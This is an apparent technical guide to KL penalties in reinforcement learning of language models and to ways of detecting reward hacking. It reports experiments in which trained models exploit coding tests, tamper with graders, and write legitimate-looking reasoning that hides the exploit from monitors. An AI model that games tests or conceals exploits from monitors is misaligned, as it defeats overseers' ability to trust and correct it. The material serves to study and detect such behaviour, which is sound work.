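Developers trust the reference partly because it learned from people. Cohen and colleagues argue that a policy close to an imitator may still be far from the people the imitator learned from. Suppose human agents never insult customers, but the imitator insults 0.1% of them because its training data doesn't rule out insults. The forward KL between the people and the imitator is only 0.001 nats, so the imitator is an excellent copy. A policy that insults one customer in ten diverges from the imitator by 0.37 nats, but its divergence from the people is infinite.

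Cohen and colleagues prove a more general result for an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of its data and gives shorter ones more weight. For any program that explains how people behave, there is another that behaves identically until some event happens for the first time, and then maximises reward. Past data fit both programs equally well, so the imitator must give the second some weight. If the second program is 20 bits longer, its weight is about a millionth of the first one's. A policy that switches to it after the event adds about 14 nats, once, to its KL divergence from the imitator. This amount grows extremely slowly with more data, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

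One experiment tested the idea by having Mixtral, an open language model, write a conversation between a teacher and a student. The teacher's side was trained with reinforcement learning to get replies that a sentiment classifier scored as positive. The policy's design capped its total KL divergence at 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

The teachers learned to send empty messages. The student then often replied with an empty message too, which received a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the divergence came from the first few empty messages, because after several of them, another is also likely under the reference policy. GPT-3.5 judged the trained teacher better than the untrained one in only 15% of comparisons at 10 nats and 11% at 20 nats.

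Longer conversations with the same total budget had a lower divergence per token, but silence was about as common as in shorter ones at 10 nats and more common at 20. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend that developers think in terms of total divergence, not divergence per token. The experiment had only three or four runs at each budget, and the researchers discarded one run because it had learned too little. It also doesn't test the theorem directly, because Mixtral isn't the idealised imitator and silence is a simple behaviour whether or not it maximises reward.

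To fix this, they propose a more cautious reference that keeps a set of plausible explanations of human behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If the true explanation is in the set, any policy whose KL divergence from this reference is within a given limit is also within that limit of how people actually behave. The probabilities add up to less than one, and the system asks a person for help with the remaining probability.

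Cohen and colleagues knew of no practical way to build such a reference for a language model. Even a perfect one would not change the KL divergence needed to amplify a fault. If people show a fault 1% of the time, a policy could still show it every time with a divergence of 4.6 nats.

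## How a KL penalty can change what written reasoning reveals

Developers can sometimes catch reward exploitation by reading the policy's written reasoning, but a KL penalty can make this harder. The penalty applies to every token the policy generates, so it also pulls the reasoning toward what the reference would have written. If the policy can carry out an exploit without describing it, its reasoning may continue to look ordinary.

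### An unintended reward for familiar reasoning

Suppose a policy spends 40 tokens of its reasoning on planning an exploit, and these tokens have an average log-ratio of 0.5. With a β of 0.02, the KL penalty for the plan is 0.4 points. If passing the tests earns 4 points, the reward still far exceeds the penalty, but a policy that reaches the same exploit after reasoning that is more likely under the reference policy avoids the 0.4-point penalty.

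The penalty therefore acts as a small reward for familiar reasoning, even if the developers never grade the reasoning. Golechha, Black and Bloom call this an implicit reward in *Preliminary investigation: KL penalties in RL can increase CoT unfaithfulness*, a June 2026 post from the UK AI Security Institute. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, another name for written reasoning.) Using a distinction from researchers at Google DeepMind, they explain that such a reward does harm when it conflicts with the reward on the output. The two conflict if reasoning that scores well cannot describe the steps needed for a high-scoring output. Plans to exploit the tests are rare under the reference policy, so the KL penalty discourages the policy from writing them down.

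This conflict doesn't always lead to concealment. If the policy has to reason about an exploit in order to find it, the test reward also reinforces that reasoning and can outweigh the penalty. Concealment is a risk mainly when the exploit is simple enough to carry out without written reasoning. In tests by Golechha and colleagues, three commercial models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini) could almost always find known exploits in several test environments without writing any reasoning.

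### The June 2026 experiments

Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo-3-32B, an open model, on coding problems that it solved less than 2% of the time. They reused the exploitable tests from their March experiments, again with prompts that told the model not to exploit them. The reward depended on passing the tests and on putting the reasoning inside the right tags, but not on what the reasoning contained.

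The researchers trained the model with a KL penalty on three random seeds and without one on three others. The policies learned to exploit the tests in both cases. An AI judge then checked whether each response's reasoning matched its code. Reasoning is called unfaithful when it doesn't match, for example when a model reasons about a legitimate solution but submits code that exploits the tests. Reasoning was consistently less faithful in the runs with the penalty.

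The researchers also trained Qwen-2.5-32B, with one seed per setting. About 70% of its reasoning was unfaithful even without the KL penalty, so concealment doesn't require one. With the penalty, nearly 100% was unfaithful. The researchers suggest that Qwen's earlier training on correct solutions to similar problems may have made it tend to write honest-looking reasoning.

With a β of 0.02, the penalty made up only about 2% to 3% of the loss. It can still affect whether the model states an exploit in its reasoning, because stated and unstated exploits earn the same 4 points for passing the tests, so even a small difference in penalty can favor one over the other.

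The Olmo result is fairly good evidence that the effect is real in this setting, though three runs per condition is a small sample. Even if all three penalised runs had less faithful reasoning than the other three, chance alone would produce that order one time in 20. The post also reports no comparison of the judge's verdicts with human labels.

### How the reasoning and the exploit could separate

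The chain rule divides the divergence of a response into two parts:

KL(response) = KL(reasoning) + E[KL(answer | reasoning)].

The second term compares how the two models would answer after the same reasoning, averaged over the policy's own reasoning.

Suppose the reference policy writes a plan to use an exploit in one response in 1,000 and follows that plan 90% of the time. After ordinary reasoning, it uses the exploit one time in 10,000. The table gives the minimum KL divergence from the reference, in nats, for each of two policies that always use the exploit.

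| Policy | Reasoning | Answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans the exploit in its reasoning | 6.91 | 0.11 | 7.01 |
| Reasons normally, then uses the exploit | 0.00 | 9.21 | 9.21 |

The second policy's reasoning is almost indistinguishable from the reference's, but its answers are very unlikely to follow from that reasoning under the reference.

In this example, a penalty on the total would favour stating the exploit. If the reference used the exploit after ordinary reasoning one time in 100, the second policy's total would be 4.61 nats, and the same penalty would favour concealing it. The optimal-policy formula gives the same result, because stated and unstated exploits earn equal rewards.

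Golechha and colleagues put the KL penalty in the loss, where it can favour concealment in both cases because it pulls each token toward the reference according to that token's own divergence. It pulls the reasoning tokens back for the 6.91 nats they add, but doesn't account for the 9 nats by which they reduce the answer's divergence. Putting the penalty in the reward, and penalising each token for later divergence as well as its own, would account for that reduction. This is only a prediction, because the June experiments did not compare the two placements.

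At first, the test reward can keep the policy writing out its plan to use the exploit. With the probabilities in the example, reasoning that plans the exploit earns an average of 3.6 points, while ordinary reasoning earns less than 0.1 because the model can rarely solve the problem honestly. But the policy may later learn to use the exploit whatever reasoning it has written beforehand. Planning then earns no extra reward, so the KL penalty can pull the reasoning back to normal.

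Golechha and colleagues favour the explanation that the penalty suppresses reasoning that describes the exploit. They also considered whether the policy had memorised the exploits, since the same few worked on every problem. Memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because the Olmo runs without a penalty learned the same exploits with faithful reasoning. The policy might instead work out the exploit internally, without using the written text. They consider this hard to distinguish from memorisation and do not settle on a mechanism.

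### Logging reasoning and answers separately

The June post also reports the divergence separately for reasoning and code. In a run whose reasoning concealed the exploit, the divergence on reasoning tokens was much lower than in a run that the researchers had rewarded for faithful reasoning. Some of that gap is expected, because the reward for faithfulness pushed the second policy to write about exploits, which the reference policy seldom did. The comparison shows that low divergence on reasoning tokens doesn't rule out an exploit, but it doesn't establish that the split can be used to distinguish an exploiting policy from an honest one.

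Developers should log each response's total KL and token count separately for the reasoning and the answer, because an average over the whole response can hide a change in the answer. If the second policy in the example writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning and a 200-token answer, its 9.21 nats average 0.046 per answer token but only 0.004 per token over the whole response.

| Reasoning | Answer | Possible causes |
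|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Unstated exploit; new answer format or coding style |
| High | Low | Stated exploit; better problem solving; longer reasoning |
| High | High | Broad change of style or language; collapse |
| Low | Low | Little change; exploit that was already common under the reference |

The first row is a reason to read the responses whose answers have the highest log-ratios and check whether the reasoning explains what the answer does. It isn't evidence of exploitation by itself, because a penalty also lowers the reasoning divergence of honest policies.

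The program also has to separate the reasoning from the answer correctly. When Golechha and colleagues re-examined the GPT-OSS models from their March experiments, they found that the models had learned to write two passages of reasoning in a row and to describe the exploits in only one of them. A script that assumed the reasoning ended after the first passage would have logged the second as part of the answer.

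### Remedies

Dropping the penalty removes this pressure, but the reasoning may then drift into text that people can't read. Golechha and colleagues tested two alternatives.

**Penalising only the answer tokens** roughly halved the rate of unfaithful reasoning. It may not have helped more because, with the penalty in the loss, the reasoning tokens are no longer pulled toward the reference but aren't pushed toward describing the exploit either. Pressure on answers can also affect reasoning, because the same weights produce both. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note, describes this effect in experiments that penalised only the final output, either for containing certain words or for getting a poor grade from an AI judge.

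**Rewarding faithful reasoning** worked better. Passing the tests earned 4 points, and the researchers subtracted 0.5 points when the judge found a mismatch. The reasoning became almost fully faithful. The policy could still earn the 4 points by exploiting the tests if it did so openly. The researchers worry that training on the judge's verdict could have side effects, including making the reasoning less useful for monitoring. For example, a policy might learn a stock phrase that satisfies the judge but gives a human reader very little information.

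*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that rewards reasoning for being informative about the answer and doesn't need a judge. The method samples several responses to a prompt and computes how likely each answer is after its own reasoning and after the reasoning from the other responses. If an answer has a probability of 0.9 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after each of three others, the average is 0.3, so the reasoning scores log(0.9/0.3), or 1.10 nats, before division by the answer's length. If the answer is equally likely after all four, the score is zero.

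This reward applies only to reasoning tokens. On answer tokens, the method limits the policy's χ² divergence from the reference policy, given the reasoning. Without that limit, the policy could raise its score by developing a private code in which familiar words signal unrelated answers.

In one test, Anwar and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained to fool its coding tests while hiding this from a monitor that read its reasoning. Their method raised the share of exploits the monitor caught from 1.4% to 37.4%, while the false alarm rate rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. With training that only rewarded longer reasoning, the monitor caught 3.9% of exploits. Even with their method, the monitor missed most exploits. The model had also learned to conceal them under direct pressure to evade the monitor, so the method may work differently on concealment caused by a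 KL penalty.

### Faithful reasoning and wider misbehaviour

Making the reasoning faithful may increase misbehaviour in other settings if the exploitation continues. Golechha and colleagues gave the trained models evaluations of misaligned behaviour unrelated to the coding problems. Models that exploited the coding tests with faithful reasoning misbehaved about three times as often as those whose reasoning concealed the exploitation. This held both for a model trained without a KL penalty and for one trained with a KL penalty and a reward for faithfulness, so the missing penalty alone doesn't explain the difference.

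The researchers suggest that a model that repeatedly writes out reasoning that leads to an exploit may learn a general willingness to misbehave, while one that doesn't may learn only the exploit itself. If so, developers face a trade-off between a model that is easier to monitor and one that misbehaves less outside training. The evidence is preliminary. In the team's March experiments, the highest average misalignment rate among models prompted this way was 6.4%, so a threefold difference may amount to only a few percentage points.

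### Later evidence

The nearest independent experiment, from *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (Lu, Mao and colleagues, 2026), compared ways of preventing exploitation while training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. With a KL penalty (β = 0.05), exploitation began at step 83 instead of step 72. In the last ten of the 160 steps, about two-thirds of responses were exploits with or without the penalty. This fits the earlier finding that modest penalties often fail to prevent exploitation. But each setting had only one seed, and the paper's discussion of whether the reasoning matched the code covers other runs, so the experiment neither confirms nor contradicts the June result.

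In the same paper, the researchers applied stronger, direct pressure to the reasoning by penalising responses that a monitor flagged after reading the reasoning and the code. Under this penalty, the share of passing responses whose reasoning matched the code fell from 96.8% to 32.2%. The policy kept exploiting the tests but described its exploits as routine engineering.

*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) supports the idea that simple exploits often go unmentioned. Biddulph and Carroll trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in three settings where the exploit required no written reasoning, such as agreeing with a user's delusion only if the user seemed trusting. Policies that exploited the reward often mentioned the exploit inconsistently. The AI judges agreed with human labels 88% of the time, close to the 93% agreement between the two human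 annotators. The study compared reinforcement learning with automatic prompt writing, so it can't show how much a KL penalty contributes.

Other indirect pressures on reasoning have had mixed effects. Anwar and colleagues found that training a model to reason more briefly made its reasoning less complete and harder to follow. But *side effects of length penalty in rl* reports that two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, were more faithful when the length penalty was stronger, in that their reasoning more often mentioned relying on a hint. The results may be compatible, because shorter reasoning can leave out many steps and still mention the hint.

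It is unclear how often the KL effect occurs in commercial training. The June experiments used two model families and a few simple exploits that worked on every problem. The largest developers don't publish whether they use a KL penalty, and accounts of the open recipes conflict. Golechha and colleagues list Kimi among the systems with a KL-style term, while Lambert reports that Kimi has no such penalty. Developers have also accidentally put direct pressure on reasoning. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, graders could see the reasoning in some training runs at both OpenAI and Anthropic. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, which found no clear damage to monitoring.

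Golechha and colleagues recommend that companies claiming not to optimise their models' reasoning also disclose any implicit rewards on it. For a KL penalty, a useful disclosure would include β, the reference policy, and whether the penalty covers the reasoning tokens.

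## Other signals to track beside the divergence

Researchers have tested several signals that could catch exploitation the divergence misses. Their main comparisons test these signals against a KL penalty rather than a KL alarm, so they don't show how much sooner than the alarm each signal would catch exploitation.

### Independent quality checks

A quality check can distinguish a correct solution from an exploit even when both add the same amount to the divergence. For code and mathematics, the easiest check to run is usually a test held out of training.

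*SimHack* labelled more than 19 million responses to programming problems this way. In one of its environments, code could earn full reward by passing only the examples printed in the prompt. A response counted as an exploit if it passed all of those examples and failed every hidden test, so a nearly correct program that missed an edge case did not count. This strict rule probably misses some exploits. For example, a program that hard-codes the examples and otherwise returns 0 would not be labelled an exploit if the right answer to any hidden test were 0.

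In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems whose ID numbers gave away the answer. To check whether the model relied on this leak, they put a wrong answer in the ID and looked at whether the response stayed correct. With the leak in place, the model got 67.9% of test problems right, but only 5.7% of its responses passed the check, compared with 48.4% for a model trained without leaks. The check takes little more than one extra response per prompt, but a developer has to know about the leak to design it.

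If no program can grade the task, people or a stronger model must grade it, as in a calibration run. People cost more, and if they follow the same instructions used to label the reward model's training data, they may repeat the mistakes in that data.

The number of responses to read depends on how rare an exploit the developers want to catch. If 1% of responses contain an exploit, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. Reading the highest-scoring responses also helps, because training reinforces only exploits that score well.

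### Disagreement among reward models

Suppose three reward models score a plain cooking answer 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and a padded one 0.8, 1.2 and 2.9. Their disagreement about the padded answer suggests that the training comparisons did not determine how much padding should affect the score. The divergence doesn't measure this disagreement, because it depends only on the policy and the reference. Measuring it requires no new labels during the run, but developers have to train the extra models and run each of them on every response they want to check.

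Most research on ensembles of reward models has used them to improve training rather than to warn of problems. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports that Coste and colleagues and Eisenstein and colleagues both showed in 2023 that ensembles reduce exploitation of the reward model. Later methods averaged the models' weights to get a single model that needs less compute.

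Miao and colleagues compared these methods with their own reward model, InfoRM, on four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4 to judge the resulting policies. On helpfulness prompts with Llama 2, the InfoRM policy won 58.5% of comparisons and lost 13.9% against a policy trained on one ordinary reward model. Against a policy trained on the lowest score in an ensemble, it won 44.0% and lost 17.7%.

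For all four language models, on both helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, policies trained with a reward model ensemble came closer to InfoRM's performance than the policy trained with a single reward model. Adding a KL penalty to the single reward model narrowed the gap for all four models on harmlessness, but for only two on helpfulness. Averaging the reward models' weights was also less consistent than combining their scores. The methods were compared with InfoRM and not with each other, so these results are only indirect evidence that ensembles work better than a KL penalty. They also don't test whether disagreement between reward models is a useful warning sign.

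The main weakness of using disagreement between reward models as a signal is that models trained on the same comparisons tend to make the same errors. If three models had all learned to reward length, they might score a padded answer 2.8, 2.9 and 3.0, and the small spread would hide the error. Training them on separate data and from different starting models makes shared errors less likely, though it can't correct a bias common to all the labellers.

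### Stress tests of the evaluator

In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues discuss evaluator stress tests as an alternative to tracking the KL divergence, which can fail to reveal exploits that raise it only slightly. A stress test changes a response in a known way and scores it again. Removing a compliment should leave the score about the same, while deleting the oven temperature from a recipe should lower it. Developers can run these tests before training, when the divergence is still zero. Stiennon and colleagues did an early version of this by editing summaries, which exposed their reward model's preference for longer ones.

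Stress tests can also show where a gain in reward came from. If the average reward has risen by 0.7 points since the last checkpoint, and removing repeated introductions and compliments from the new responses lowers it by 0.6, most of the gain came from padding. These edits can also remove useful content, so it helps to check some of the edited responses.

Automatic graders need checking too. In a second *SimHack* environment, the policy could write its own test function and earn full reward by passing it. The researchers ran each function on a placeholder program that always returned 0 and on a known correct solution. They counted a function as harmful if it accepted the placeholder or rejected the correct solution. Developers can run these two checks on their own graders in minutes.

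Stress tests only find weaknesses that somebody thought to test for. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) automates part of the search by training one policy to find exploits in a frozen reward model and a second model to recognise those exploits from the reward model's internal representations. This requires an additional training run.

### Signals from inside the models

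**InfoRM's outlier indicator** uses the reward model's internal representation of each response. InfoRM is trained to keep information that predicts human preferences and discard the rest. Miao and colleagues record where the starting model's responses fall in this compressed space and measure how far each new response lies from them:

D = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)).

Here, s is the response's representation, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the starting model's representations. In one dimension, D is the number of standard deviations from the mean. The indicator is the share of responses with a distance so large that it would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

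If the representations follow a bell curve, about 1% of responses should therefore be flagged in a healthy run. Out of 1,000 responses, about 10 would be flagged by chance, with a standard deviation of about 3, so 30 flagged responses would be a clear warning.

The researchers tested the idea on the same four language models and 15 datasets, and responses that GPT-4 labelled as exploits consistently lay far from the rest. But GPT-4 was checking for common, known patterns, so the test provides little evidence about new ones. Developers also can't add the indicator to an existing reward model. *InfoRM* (2024), the earlier paper on the method, found that outliers in an ordinary reward model's representations were not necessarily exploits.

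**Activation monitors** look for exploitation in the policy's internal state. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned two versions of each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, one on ordinary instructions and one on examples of exploitation. They trained simple classifiers to tell the two versions apart using features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break an internal state into a small number of active features. They tested the monitor on versions fine-tuned on mixtures of the two kinds of data.

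The monitor's F1 score ranged from 0.76 to 0.95 when measured against GPT-4o's verdicts on the mixed versions. F1 combines the share of flagged responses that are exploits with the share of exploits that get flagged, with a maximum of 1. It depends heavily on how common exploits are. If 80% of responses were exploits, a monitor that flagged everything would score 0.89.

Once trained, the monitor needs little extra computation and can run while the policy generates text. However, its classifiers learned to separate two fine-tuned versions of a model, so they may also respond to other differences between the versions. The models learned their exploits from examples, and the results may not carry over to exploits that a policy discovers through reinforcement learning.

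*HACKTRACE* (2026) reports that the offline version of its detector for exploits in code reaches an AUROC of 0.998 within problems. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random exploit above a random honest response, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Detectors trained on whether a response attempted an exploit were 0.05 to 0.15 AUROC better at separating failed attempts from honest failures than detectors trained on outcomes. Catching failed attempts could be useful early in training, before exploits start to earn reward.

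Wang, Pham and colleagues developed **gradient fingerprints**, a method they call GRIFT. For each response, GRIFT computes how the weights of small modules added in five layers would have to change to make that response more likely. It compresses each result into a short vector and sorts the vectors into two clusters. A strong language model then examines 16 responses from the middle of each cluster to decide which cluster contains the exploits.

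GRIFT detected exploits with an F1 of about 0.8 on both logic puzzles and code, compared with about 0.6 for a test that cut the reasoning short and forced an early answer. A language model that read the reasoning scored about 0.4 on the puzzles and 0.1 on code. On the maths problems with leaked answers, GRIFT detected exploits from the earliest checkpoints, well before they became dominant at around step 20.

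These exploits were hard to find by reading because the written reasoning looked legitimate. GRIFT's performance fell once exploits made up more than 90% of responses, because its clustering method tends to produce groups of similar size. A sudden drop in flagged responses could mean that exploits now make up nearly all responses. Calculating gradients for every response also takes more compute than recording activations.

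**Hidden states** can also feed into the reward. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* that the policy's hidden states were more similar for responses with the same human preference label than for responses with different labels, especially in deep layers. They gave these states to the reward model and updated a small part of that model at every training step, which raised win rates on a dialogue benchmark by 5.2% to 8.0%.

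This method is meant to improve training, and the researchers did not test it as a detector. The updates also treat the responses that the reward model scores highest and lowest as the better and worse examples. If the reward model confidently scores padded answers higher, these updates could reinforce the error.

### Language models that read transcripts

A language model can read a response and estimate the probability that it contains an exploit. This requires no access to the policy's weights and gives a reason that people can check. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combines eleven public datasets of exploits and honest responses into a benchmark, and tests six inexpensive models on 5,021 transcripts from six of those datasets.

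The table lists the five models with results on all six datasets. Two of the datasets, MALT and TRACE, contain long transcripts of agents using tools.

| Detector | AUROC | False alarms | Accuracy on MALT and TRACE | Accuracy on the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 3.5% | 80.2% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 2.2% | 82.5% | 95.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 6.4% | 81.2% | 91.9% |
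| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 6.2% | 76.2% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 35.3% | 83.0% | 73.6% |

The four strongest detectors were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on the agent transcripts, mostly because they missed more exploits. Transcript length may explain the drop, but the datasets also differ in their tasks, kinds of exploit and labelling methods. The lower figures are the better guide for agent training.

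When exploits are rare, even a low false alarm rate can make most flags false. If half of the transcripts contained exploits, Gemini's accuracy implies that it caught about 89% of them. Among 1,000 responses with 10 exploits, it would then flag about 9 exploits and 22 honest responses. The share of flagged responses is still useful for detecting a large increase in exploits, since it would rise from about 3% to 20% if exploits rose from 1% to 20% of responses.

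A detector's performance also depends on which parts of the transcript it sees. Removing the policy's reasoning lowered the AUROC of Qwen 3.5 Flash from 0.977 to 0.950 on a smaller set of 800 transcripts, but raised that of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.779 to 0.849 on nearly the full set. With only the reasoning, Qwen 3.5 Flash reached 0.645. A detector should therefore see the answer and tool calls too, especially since a KL penalty can make the reasoning less informative.

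Fine-tuning a detector on known exploits doesn't guarantee that it will recognise others. Quan and colleagues fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter model on five datasets and tested it on the sixth, rotating through all six. Average AUROC rose from 0.859 to 0.895, but AUROC on one dataset fell by 0.140. Developers should test a detector on transcripts from their own environment before relying on it.

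### Predicting exploitation before training

Before training, the divergence is zero, so it can't be used to predict how soon exploitation might take over. The starting model's exploit rate isn't enough to predict this either. In *SimHack*, some models that exploited the tests more often at the start took longer to reach the onset, which the paper defines as the first step at which at least half of responses are exploits.

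*SimHack* predicts the onset with a small simulator. For each prompt, the simulator keeps the probabilities of a correct response, an exploit and anything else. At every simulated step, it samples responses and updates the probabilities:

new probabilities ∝ α × old probabilities + β.

α strengthens or weakens what the policy already does on a prompt, and β lets an exploit learned on one prompt spread to others. The researchers fitted both to ten runs with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then predicted the median onset for eight training recipes with a 4-billion-parameter model.

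The simulator's average error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for using five real runs of each recipe to predict five others. Both errors were zero for one recipe, probably because exploitation never reached 50%, in which case the paper counts the last step as the onset. Without that recipe, the errors are 12.9% and 26.9%, so the simulator's error is still about half as large.

The researchers also used the simulator to choose four orderings of the training prompts. In real runs, exploitation set in 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orderings, and accuracy before that point was 4.7% higher in relative terms. One of the ordinary orderings put easy problems first, which led to early exploitation, so the gain over a good ordering would be smaller. Sampling more responses per prompt also made exploitation set in earlier, perhaps because the policy found rare exploits sooner.

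The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, and one run of the larger model took about 49. The researchers also sampled about a million responses, 1,024 for each of 992 problems, to measure the starting behaviour. Such a forecast is worthwhile mainly for developers who will compare many recipes on the same problems, and it covers only exploits they already know how to detect.

### When training uses the signal

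Each of these signals becomes less reliable once training optimises against it. If a monitor's score lowers the reward, the policy can increase its reward either by exploiting less or by finding exploits the monitor misses. *SimHack* cites work by Baker and colleagues that found policies learning to hide exploits this way, and the experiments by Lu and colleagues described earlier also fit this pattern.

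Miao and colleagues use InfoRM's distance as a warning and, separately, as a penalty. Under the penalty, few outliers could mean that the policy has stopped exploiting the reward, or that it now exploits it through responses whose representations lie close to those of ordinary ones. *Adversarial Reward Auditing* has the same problem, because its detector lowers the reward for suspicious responses. A low KL divergence likewise partly reflects the penalty's strength once developers penalise it.

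Training against a signal can still be worthwhile. Wang, Pham and colleagues stopped a run before exploitation became dominant, removed the responses that GRIFT flagged and fine-tuned the model on the remaining correct ones. True accuracy rose from 30.5% to 37.1% on mathematics and from 19.6% to 23.3% on code. Fine-tuning on a random selection gave 32.0% and 15.9%. They filtered only once, so the policy had little opportunity to adapt to the detector.

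Choosing checkpoints by a signal also optimises that signal, but only weakly. By the best-of-n formula, picking the best of ten checkpoints applies at most 1.4 nats of selection, while reinforcement learning can optimise against a monitor at every update. Developers can therefore use a signal to decide when to stop a run without ruining the signal, but they should keep at least one quality measure out of the reward, the data filtering and the choice of checkpoint.

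### A recommended set

A small team can cover the most important risks by checking quality, tracking the divergence and regularly reading the model's outputs. A large developer can add signals that need more labels, models or engineering.

| Signal | Small team | Large developer | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality on held-out prompts | Hidden tests or a stronger judge | The same, plus fresh human labels | Stop after a clear fall |
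| Exploits confirmed by a person | Read 20 top-scoring responses at each quality check, and 300 random ones at a few checkpoints | Read larger samples, grouped by task | Stop if they are spreading or if the policy tampers with its grader |
| Divergence from the original reference | Total per response | The same, with reasoning and answers separate | Pause at the budget; read samples after a sudden jump |
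| Transcript detector | One inexpensive model on a sample | Several models on all agent transcripts | Read flagged responses |
| Reward-model disagreement | A second model trained on separate data | Several models with different data and starting points | Read the responses with the largest disagreement |
| Evaluator stress test | A few dozen edited responses before training | The same, plus a policy trained to find exploits | Fix the reward before training; read samples if a later test fails |
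| Internal detector | None | One activation monitor kept out of training | Read flagged responses |
| Forecast of the onset | None | When comparing many recipes | Change the recipe |

Only the first two signals should stop a run, because they show directly that the responses have become worse or that the policy is cheating. With 400 comparisons per checkpoint, a fall of 7 percentage points in the win rate is about two standard errors. A smaller fall is a reason to collect more comparisons before deciding whether to stop.

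For exploits that don't involve tampering with the grader, a reasonable rule is to stop training if people confirm exploits in more than 5% of a random sample, or if their share doubles between two samples large enough to rule out chance. *SimHack* defines onset as the point when half of responses are exploits, which would be much too late to stop. One confirmed case of a policy changing its own grader is enough reason to stop, because every later reward from that grader may be false.

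The remaining signals raise too many false alarms, or have been tested too little on real reinforcement-learning runs, to be used to stop training automatically. A small team that can track only one of them should probably choose the transcript detector, because it needs no extra training and people can use its flags to decide which responses to read first.
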